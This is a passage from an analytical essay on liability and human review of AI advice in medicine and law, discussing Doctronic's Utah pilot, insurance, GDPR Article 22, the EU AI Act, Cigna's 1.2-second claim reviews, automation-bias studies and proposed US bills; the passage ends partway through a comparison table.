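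Doctronic had meanwhile tried to limit its liability through its terms of service. According to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was more. Someone renewing one drug every month at $4 would have paid $24 in six months, so her cap would have been $200.

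The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now says its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to insure against AI errors or self-insure. A court might have refused to enforce Doctronic's terms anyway, as a California court did with the hospital waiver in Tunkl. But the company had malpractice cover while denying malpractice liability in its terms, and a regulator had to object to those terms.

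### An eye test whose maker accepts liability

In 2018, US regulators allowed LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In a trial of 900 diabetic patients, it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

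Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for its software's diagnoses when clinics use it as labeled. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, has argued that doctors shouldn't be liable for a decision they bought the software to make because they weren't comfortable making it themselves. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019, calling on developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis. Clinics are still liable for their own mistakes, such as using the test on the wrong kind of patient or losing a referral.

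The promise is affordable partly because the task is narrow. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software will miss about 26 of them. Few of those misses should lead to a payment, because the disease usually develops slowly and next year's test gives another chance to catch it. A developer couldn't predict its losses nearly as well for a chatbot that answers any medical question.

When Digital Diagnostics and Doctronic removed the doctor, there was still an insured defendant to sue. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies remove doctors so that nobody can be sued. But Digital Diagnostics needed federal authorization and had to persuade clinics to buy its product, and Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to let ChatGPT answer health questions, and it relies on disclaimers and a cap on damages. So a company may accept liability mainly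 when someone else can refuse to let it operate.

### Why a clinic might pay more for a machine that answers for itself

A clinic can save money by buying such a product even if the total liability goes up. The following table uses invented costs per test.

| Cost to the clinic | AI that its doctors check | Autonomous AI, maker liable |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $10 | $25 |
| Doctor's time | $15 | $0 |
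| Clinic's own expected liability | $3 | $1 |
| Total | $28 | $26 |

If $5 of the $25 fee covers the maker's expected payments to patients, expected liability doubles from $3 to $6 per test. The clinic still saves $2 because it no longer pays a doctor to look at the images.

It matters who bears the $5 risk because the clinic doesn't know that the risk is worth $5. If it did, then in theory the maker could cut its fee to $20 and leave the clinic liable, and the clinic would be no worse off, since its total would still be $26. But a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs might guess that the risk is worth $20, or worry that her own insurer won't pay. The maker has trial data and can spread the risk over many clinics, so its promise to bear the risk is worth more to the clinic than it costs the maker. Liability can encourage automation this way without weakening any patient's claim.

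The promise hasn't made AI screening for diabetic eye disease common. In a 2023 NEJM AI paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 insurance claims for it in a large US database. More than 30 million people in the US have diabetes.

### What insurers will cover

Businesses usually carry general liability insurance, which pays if, for example, a customer slips in the shop. In January 2026, new standard wording became available from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, that lets insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including cover for professional mistakes. Both exclusions are optional, so we can't infer from them how many businesses have lost cover.

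An insurance exclusion for any injury arising from generative AI could still apply after a person has approved the output. If so, the exclusion makes AI advice riskier for the deployer without giving it a reason to employ a reviewer. General liability policies often exclude professional services already, and a clinic depends mainly on its malpractice policy, so an AI exclusion in a general liability policy matters most to ordinary businesses that add a chatbot.

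In December 2023 Covington (2023) reported that malpractice insurers hadn't yet revised their policies for AI, and that existing policies might still pay where AI risks resembled human ones. Physicians in an American Medical Association survey were most concerned about whether their insurance would cover AI tools. By May 2025 insurers were re-evaluating their policies and how they assess risk, according to ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025).

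Malpractice policies typically cover the professional services of the people and organizations they insure. A doctor who approves a bad AI draft has probably provided such a service. If software advises a patient and no insured professional sees the advice, the insurer has stronger grounds to dispute the claim. A clinic with an old policy therefore has a reason to keep a doctor on every case. A doctor who approves drafts unread might satisfy the policy just as well, but a careful reviewer would be easier to defend. Peter Kolbert, who handles claims at Healthcare Risk Advisors, advises clinicians to document everything they do, according to Catherman (2025).

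Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Pearl Health's *The Missing Market* lists a 2025 policy from Armilla, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that covers hallucinations and declining model performance. It also lists a March 2026 policy for small businesses from HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, that covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. On that description, HSB's policy would cover a shop if a customer was injured following its chatbot's advice about mixing cleaning products, but not an accountant whose chatbot cost a client $50,000 in tax.

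Insurers also worry about many losses from a single cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. A human reviewer at each clinic could reduce that risk by catching some of the errors. We would need quotes for the same service with and without a reviewer to see whether insurers offer better terms for having one, but they don't appear to have published any.

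### What developers require of deployers

Some developers use their contracts to keep a professional involved. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to give tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review such advice, as well as financial advice, before it reaches consumers. A startup that built an unsupervised legal chatbot on either company's model could breach its contract even if the chatbot harmed no one. If the chatbot did cause harm, the developer would have a good argument that the startup should bear the loss.

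These clauses are consistent with developers wanting someone else to blame, but also with a sincere concern for safety. OpenAI's own consumer product, ChatGPT, answers individual health questions with no professional present, which somewhat weakens the safety explanation.

Hospitals have signed similar contracts before. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in JAMA how makers of electronic health records used "hold harmless" clauses, which left doctors and hospitals responsible even for errors in the software. Anderson notes that makers of these records have very rarely been sued, and expects the same for AI. Contracts are probably only part of the reason, because a patient isn't bound by what her hospital signed. Suing a doctor is also simpler, since the patient knows the doctor's name and courts have long heard such cases.

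A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask developers to cover the hospital's losses and carry insurance, as Mello and her co-author Neel Guha advise. At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, will accept liability for its product's diagnoses. Hospitals rarely publish these contracts, so it is harder to establish what vendors agree to privately.

### The reasons companies give

Doctronic and Utah cite missed doses, delays, cost and doctors' workload as reasons to automate prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic also points to waits of about 26 days for a first appointment in large cities, according to Medical Economics (2026). None of these reasons involves lawsuits. Mello adds that patients who request renewals by email are asking doctors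 for unpaid work. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Perrone that he imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients.

A company that removed doctors in order to pay fewer injured patients probably wouldn't announce it, so silence about that motive proves little. Doctronic's $4 fee is better evidence. A doctor who costs $150 an hour would use up the whole fee in 96 seconds, while liability would cost 30 cents per renewal if one renewal in a million led to a $300,000 payment. All of these figures except the fee are invented, but liability would have to be many times higher to matter as much as wages.

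The timing in Utah also suggests that licensing was the main obstacle. Tort law was the same before and after the agreement, but the state was now willing to let software authorize a renewal, and Doctronic launched within three months of getting that permission. Marketplace reported that by June 2026 the company was in talks to expand to Arizona and Wyoming. Both states' constitutions forbid laws that cap damages for injury or death, so a company looking mainly for low liability would have better options elsewhere. Arizona already had a program for testing AI under relaxed rules, and Wyoming was preparing one. The talks may have had other causes, but licensing would explain them better than liability would.

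People in these industries who mention liability usually cite it as a reason for caution, as Brian Daly of the SEC did for investment management. But doctors and registered advisers stay liable when they use AI, so we can infer little from their caution about a technology company that can offer the same advice under its own terms of service.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of liability on whether companies keep human reviewers. A good one would compare deployers that pay similar wages, face the same licensing rules and use the same AI, but can expect to pay different amounts when patients are hurt. State caps on malpractice damages create some of that variation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used such reforms in a 2017 study of medical devices, and found that limits on health care providers' liability were followed by about 14% fewer device patents. This suggests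 that doctors who face more liability want more technology that helps them avoid it. But the inventions it counted predate the current wave of AI, and a new device may help a doctor do her job without replacing her.

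## Laws that require or reward a human reviewer

Utah had to waive its licensing rules before Doctronic could plan to renew prescriptions without a doctor. Other laws make it harder to remove the reviewer. European and Californian rules restrict what a company may leave to software, and US device law exempts some software if a doctor can check its reasoning. For the companies they cover, these rules can easily matter more than a saving on lawsuits. But a company can satisfy most of them more easily with a cheap reviewer than with a good one.

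### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if she explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let her have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more. The person can also sue for damages, including purely financial loss.

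A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in the SCHUFA case makes this riskier. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

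The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies have to comply even if nobody complains.

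Suppose a developer runs a service that recommends whether hospital patients should have surgery, and doctors follow it 98% of the time. If the developer processes the patients' data itself, as SCHUFA did, its recommendation might count as the decision. The developer would then have a reason to want doctors to exercise their own judgment, a reason it mostly lacks under the American learned intermediary rule. But doctors may agree with the software so often because it is right, and the court didn't explain how to distinguish justified agreement from rubber-stamping.

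Article 22 probably doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot for a dosing schedule, because she decides whether to follow it. It would more likely apply if her insurer's software rejected her claim for the drug.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, says the proposal would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, whereas the current rule prohibits them with exceptions. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position in October 2026 but the European Parliament had yet to agree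 its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*).

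Neither article generally requires a person to check each piece of advice before anyone acts on it. The only exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm each match. A hospital could therefore argue that one nurse watching a dashboard for a thousand patients is enough. The articles set no minimum time for a review. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight.

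The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Medical AI is also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to certify it. The list doesn't include investment advice, or legal advice to consumers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their designs later change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make its product safer.

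### California's definition of a reviewer

California's privacy regulator has come closer to defining what a reviewer must do. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about health care, lending, housing, education and work, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. A business that uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making must notify people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it uses the technology.

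A business avoids these duties if a human is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyze it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Supervised decisions therefore require less paperwork than automated ones. For many decisions, a business can also let people appeal to a human reviewer instead of offering an opt-out, so it pays for review only when someone appeals. The rules don't cover investment advice, and other privacy laws govern much of the data that doctors and insurers hold.

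California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter but applies only to health insurers and health plans. They may not let software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law doesn't cover consumer chatbots, and federal law keeps states from regulating the many employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

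### Software that a doctor can check

Since 2016, federal law has exempted some medical software from device regulation if it advises health professionals instead of patients. Software that analyzes medical images, such as AI that reads brain scans, doesn't qualify. The developer must also intend professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, without relying primarily on the software.

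A program that suggests an epilepsy dose to a neurologist and cites the guideline it used could fall outside the FDA's regulation of medical devices. If the developer offered the same program to patients to manage their treatment, it could be a regulated device. Keeping the doctor can therefore let the developer avoid an FDA review, but the developer also gives up any chance that federal approval will block patients' claims. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives doctors a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

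The exemption depends on what the software allows a doctor to do. A program doesn't become a regulated device because a neurologist never opens the guideline it cites, so its developer can benefit from the exemption even if customers approve all of the program's advice without reading it. A hospital could still be sued for malpractice, and it would bear that cost itself.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

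The best-known example of cursory human review comes from the American insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for a given diagnosis. The system sent mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

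Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that comes to $15,000. Giving each claim five minutes would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million.

One denied claim was for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been necessary. Few patients go that far, and ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected only about 5% to appeal. Under federal law on employer health plans, patients who win generally get only the benefit they should have received. If an insurer wrongly denies $350 tests, and 5% of patients appeal and win, it pays back an average of $17.50 per test and saves $332.50.

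Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it covered low-cost tests and procedures and helped doctors get paid faster, and that nobody was refused care because the review came after treatment. Cigna has a point that some mismatches don't need much thought, since reading the patient's file won't change the answer if the plan never covers a test for that diagnosis. But medical necessity can depend on the individual patient, as it did for van Terheyden. A patient who gets an unexpected bill has also been harmed, even if they weren't refused care.

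Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (Kisting-Leung v. Cigna). In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, including claims based on plan terms under which a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. There appears to have been no final ruling since then on whether the reviews were legal.

### Five tests of meaningful oversight

A court or regulator could test for meaningful oversight by looking at the reviewer's time, competence, information and authority, and at the record of overrides. Applied to PxDx as ProPublica described it, the tests give these results:

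| Condition | Test | PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Do the logs show enough time to read the evidence? | Fails, at 1.2 seconds on average |
| Competence | Does the reviewer catch known errors planted in the queue? | Unknown, though the reviewers were doctors |
| Information | Does the reviewer look at evidence beyond the software's output? | Fails, if doctors didn't open the files |
| Authority | Can the reviewer change a result without needing permission or losing pay? | Unclear |
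| Overrides | How often does the reviewer change a result, and how often correctly? | No published figures |

Planting errors in the AI's advice would probably be the most informative test, because it measures what the reviewer catches. Airports similarly test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The test would be inexpensive for a hospital, as long as the planted errors never reached a patient.

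Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If software is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 0.1%, the reviewer catches at most one error in twenty. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, since the reviewer may be rejecting good advice. To find out, someone has to check a sample of both overrides and approvals against what happened to the patients.

California's privacy rules cover a reviewer's competence, information and authority. The AI Act covers competence and authority, and partly covers information. None of the laws in this section expressly sets a minimum time per case or makes companies measure how often their reviewers are right to override the software. These conditions cost the most to meet or would reveal the most about a bad reviewer.

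### Do reviewers improve results?

Even a well-qualified reviewer with enough time may miss an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 study in Radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

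Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors had access to a language model's advice and were free to ignore it. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got error-free advice.

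Explanations may not help much either. In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI didn't significantly reduce that loss. This is a problem for the FDA exemption, which relies on doctors being able to judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it.

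Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers began using it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomized, so something else may explain the drop, but it suggests that a reviewer who is competent when hired may not stay competent.

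Holding reviewers liable for errors can make only some of them more careful. In an extension of Obidzinski and Oytana's model of inattentive users, people who know that their attention drifts make more effort as their share of the liability grows. Others don't account for their own inattention, so liability gives them much less reason to compensate for it.

All these studies concern what happens when the AI is wrong. To decide whether a reviewer is worth having, we also need to know how often the AI is wrong and how well people do without it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%,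 and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

Across the experiments, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better, perhaps because people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the machine. If so, a law that requires a reviewer could start to make results worse as AI improves. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues also suggests this. Doctors who used GPT-4 on difficult written cases had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so the gap between AI alone and doctors using it may now be wider on cases like these.

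Results from real clinics are more encouraging. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, the AI decided which mammograms needed one radiologist and which needed two, and marked suspicious areas. Results published in 2026 show that radiologists working this way caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual system of two radiologists. They raised no more false alarms and had 44% fewer readings to do. The hospital used AI to direct the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to need it, rather than asking them to approve every output. But the trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists were still needed.

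### What is the human for?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, including Article 22 of the GDPR. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms, because officials can promise that a person will catch the mistakes, and that person then takes the blame.

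Green would require a government agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any form of human oversight it relies on. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. A hospital that followed the same approach would have to test its doctors together with its dosing software, rather than assume that they would notice a bad schedule. This seems right for software that many hospitals use in the same way, since they could share the cost of one trial. It would be a heavy burden for a small clinic that wants to try a new tool. If a legislature repealed the requirement for a reviewer without adopting Green's alternative, a patient could have one fewer defendant to sue, with no new protection in return.

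Crootof, Kaminski and Price are less skeptical of human reviewers but think the law must specify what they are for. A reviewer might correct errors, take over when the system fails, slow a decision down, explain it to the person affected, treat that person with dignity or take responsibility. These jobs require different knowledge and amounts of time. Someone who corrects dosing errors needs pharmacological knowledge and several minutes per case. Someone who explains a refused loan needs to know the reasons for it but doesn't have to check every application. Someone whose only job is to take responsibility just has to sign, and a company can satisfy a law that merely requires "a human" by appointing such a person.

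Htin makes the same complaint about the AI Act, which in his view requires oversight to be present without ensuring the capacity for it. He takes up the idea of a reviewer who slows things down, and suggests that a judge might have to enter their own reasoning before seeing a risk score. If the reasoning and the score disagreed, the system would require the judge to reconcile them. The double reading that mock jurors preferred in Bernstein's second experiment is similar, but it takes more work than pressing an approval button, because the doctor does the whole job before getting any help.

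Some of the laws are clearer about the reviewer's purpose than others. Under SB 1120, the clinician's purpose is to look at the individual patient. Article 22 seems intended partly to improve accuracy and partly to protect the right to put one's case to a person. If a patient wants a human to hear her objection, the software's higher average accuracy doesn't matter much. Vaccaro's results are therefore stronger evidence against laws meant to prevent errors than against a right to appeal to a person.

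### The cheapest possible reviewer

A liability rule that favors removing the doctor can work badly alongside a regulation that forbids it. For example, the invented clinic that answers 100,000 medication questions a year might add a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each answer, at a cost of 5 cents per answer. This example assumes that the doctor catches no errors and that patients are as likely to receive compensation as they would be after a careful review.

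| | Fully automated | Nominal review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Chance that a harm leads to payment | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Expected liability cost | $150,000 | $450,000 | $270,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $455,000 | $1,270,000 |

Without regulation, the clinic would choose full automation. If the law requires a doctor to approve every answer but doesn't check how, the clinic will choose nominal review. That costs the clinic $305,000 more a year than full automation and fails to make the advice safer. The same 50 patients get hurt, though together they can expect $300,000 more in compensation.

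The clinic would switch to careful review if skipping it became expensive enough. A regulator could achieve this with expected fines of more than $815,000 a year, the difference between the last two totals. Lawsuits could also achieve it if more than about 8.4% of the harms after nominal review led to payment. That is plausible, because a doctor who approved a dangerous dose in 1.2 seconds has almost no defense, but the review time is hard to prove. ProPublica had Cigna's internal records, while an injured patient usually doesn't have such records when she decides whether to sue.

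Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk AI to keep the system's automatically generated logs if they control them. These logs could be a patient's best evidence if they record when a doctor opened the AI's draft and when she approved it. But the minimum retention period is six months unless another law sets a different one, and many patients take longer than that to find out that something went wrong.

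## Proposals for changing who pays

Computer logs can prove that a doctor approved a dose in 1.2 seconds, but they don't settle who pays if the dose causes a seizure. Scholars and legislators have proposed many new rules for deciding this. A rule can change how much automated advice costs a company compared with supervised advice. It can also reward careful review, or only having someone sign. Several proposals do well on one of these counts and badly on the other.

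### Making doctors take part

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau want the standard of care to require doctors' meaningful participation in diagnosis, even after machines outperform them, so that medicine doesn't end up with a single mechanised way of diagnosing a condition. A hospital that let software diagnose alone would breach this standard, however accurate the software was. A hospital whose doctors approved the software's diagnoses without reading them would also breach it, if courts enforced the "meaningful" requirement.

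Proving a breach of the participation standard wouldn't be enough for a patient to win her case, because she must also show that a doctor's participation would have prevented her injury. In the hypothetical clinic that answers 100,000 medication questions a year, careful review would prevent 20 of the 50 injuries. An injured patient with no other evidence therefore has a 40% chance of being one of those 20, and courts usually require more than 50%. Her case would be much stronger if the error was obvious. For example, almost any doctor would have stopped a schedule that cut an epilepsy patient's medication to zero in a few days. The participation standard therefore makes automation more expensive mainly where the software's mistakes are obvious.

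Froomkin and his co-authors concede that their rule would require hospitals to keep paying doctors after machines could do the work. If doctors' corrections mostly make diagnoses worse, the rule would also hurt some patients today to protect others decades from now. But doctors could participate without having a veto over every diagnosis. Radiologists could read a random 5% of scans without the software, which would keep up their skills and produce data that didn't come from the machine. A specialty society could design such a scheme, but a court deciding one injury case isn't well placed to do so. The standard also wouldn't cover a chatbot company that never took on patients.

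### Stricter liability for replacing the professional

Frank Pasquale's proposal separates AI that assists professionals from AI that replaces them. Strict liability would apply to the second kind when it causes a preventable injury. This targets the cost difference directly, and the clinic's numbers show how much depends on where courts draw the line. Suppose strict liability raises the share of harms from automated advice that lead to payment from 1% to 10%, while the share for supervised advice stays at 3%. The clinic's total annual costs would be:

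| Rule | Fully automated | Nominal review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $150,000 | $455,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Strict liability for replacement; an unread approval counts as assistance | $1,500,000 | $455,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Strict liability for replacement; an unread approval counts as replacement | $1,500,000 | $1,505,000 | $1,270,000 |

Under the second rule, the clinic hires someone to click "approve" and patients are no safer, whereas under the third it pays for real reviews. So the distinction works only if courts examine what the doctor did, which again raises the difficulty of proving how long she spent and what she looked at.

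Even the third rule could lead the clinic to keep doctors who contribute nothing. If careful reviewers caught no errors, the clinic would pay $1.45 million with them and $1.5 million without them, so it would still employ them. Pasquale might not mind much, as he argues in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should complement professionals and not replace them. Someone who cares mainly about preventing injuries should mind, and might prefer a rule under which the clinic pays for the same share of harms whether or not a doctor was involved, because then it saves money on liability only by hurting fewer people.

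### Making the developer, hospital and doctor liable together

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* proposes treating the doctor, the hospital and the AI's manufacturer as a single enterprise that is strictly liable to the patient. The patient wouldn't have to find out whether the error came from the model, the hospital's settings or a rushed doctor. This might have helped Joshua Sampson's widow in Alabama, where HeartWise argued that diagnosis was the clinic's job.

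Splitting damages between parties can weaken each one's incentive to be careful. In the clinic example, each careful review prevents an average of $60 of harm. If every injured patient received full compensation and the clinic paid a third of it, a review would save the clinic $20. The clinic would still pay $10 for a review but not $25, even though a $25 review would prevent more harm than it cost. The usual answer is that the parties can fix this by contract. The developer could offer a discount to clinics that review carefully, since careful review would reduce the developer's share of damages too. That seems plausible for a large hospital and its main supplier, but much less so for a family doctor who clicked through a standard agreement.

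An older proposal would put all the liability on the institution. In 1993 President Clinton's health care advisers considered making health plans liable for malpractice in place of individual doctors. Doctors' groups opposed it, partly because they feared that whoever bore the liability would tell them how to practise. Some of that control would be useful when doctors review AI drafts. The hospital decides how many drafts each doctor has to check in an hour, and the doctor often can't refuse.

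Under either version, careful review would cover its cost only if many injured people were paid. In the clinic example, about one harm in six would have to lead to payment. In a 1991 study of hospitals in New York, Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that under 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Strict liability would probably raise that share, because lawyers would take cases they now turn down, but many patients never learn that anyone made a mistake.

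The common enterprise proposal also concerns clinical AI. If strict liability applied to a hospital's AI but not to a consumer chatbot, a company could reduce its liability by offering a chatbot directly to consumers, without a hospital or doctor involved.

### The RISE Act

The RISE Act, sponsored by Senator Lummis, would protect AI developers when professionals use their products. Her office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Lummis says professionals should be "ultimately responsible" for the advice they give.

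Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would receive the immunity only if it published a model card, which describes the training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the standing instructions that users normally don't see. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still sue for fraud.

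These documents would help a hospital choose between products. They would be less useful to a doctor checking a particular taper schedule, because she could know that the model sometimes gets tapers wrong without knowing whether it got this one wrong.

Suppose the doctor in the epilepsy case read the schedule and approved it. A jury puts the patient's loss at $300,000 and finds the developer 60% to blame and the clinic 40%. With the immunity, the developer pays nothing. In states where any one defendant can be made to pay the whole loss, the clinic owes $300,000 and probably can't recover the developer's $180,000, because the bill overrides "any claim arising under State law" for such an error. In states where defendants pay only their own share, the patient might get just $120,000. If she had used a chatbot at home, the bill wouldn't protect the developer.

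The bill would therefore give developers an incentive to sell to professionals, but make supervised advice more expensive for a clinic. Supporters could reply that hospitals can demand a lower price or an indemnity in return. Large hospitals might get such terms, though the bill doesn't specify whether its immunity would override a promise to indemnify.

The bill contains a hint of a test for good review, because it defines a learned professional as someone who, among other things, "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". If the doctor approved the schedule without opening it, the patient could argue that no learned professional used the product and that the immunity doesn't apply. The developer would answer that the definition describes the kind of person the doctor is, not what she did in this case. To make the developer pay part of the damages, the clinic would have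 to argue that its own doctor hadn't exercised any judgment.

Telehealth companies could benefit especially from the bill, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who offers an AI product under their own brand, even if another company built it. A telehealth company could offer such a product, pay outside doctors to approve its drafts, and claim immunity as a developer for the software's errors. It could then argue that it isn't liable for the doctors' errors because they are independent contractors.

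The American Medical Association's proposal to protect doctors who use AI as intended would leave patients worse off if Congress combined it with this bill. The developer would be immune because a doctor used the software, and the doctor would be protected because the software was at fault. The patient could still sue a hospital that had required its doctors to use the product, but if a doctor in a small practice had chosen it herself, the patient might have nobody to sue.

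### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers pay more. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI* (2025), Hawley's office quotes him asking why AI should be different from a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. They could sue a developer for careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue under strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. A plaintiff claiming careless design would normally have to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, but the bill doesn't expressly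 require this for a strict liability claim.

Two of the bill's provisions matter most to people who take advice from a chatbot. It counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule wouldn't bar a suit by the woman who lost a $200,000 claim because she missed the deadline to file it. It also bans terms and conditions that unreasonably limit liability, which would put OpenAI's $100 liability cap in serious doubt. The new EU product liability directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

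The bill is more lenient toward deployers. Under the bill, a clinic that uses AI as the developer intended isn't liable, and a court must dismiss the clinic from the federal suit if the developer is in the case and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the clinic takes the developer's place, so clinics would have a reason to check a small supplier's finances. Ordinary malpractice claims would probably survive, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protections.

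The two Senate bills would treat the wrong dose very differently:

| How the schedule reached the patient | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor read it and approved it | She can sue the doctor and the clinic, but not a developer that met the conditions | She can sue the developer over a defect, and the doctor and clinic for malpractice |
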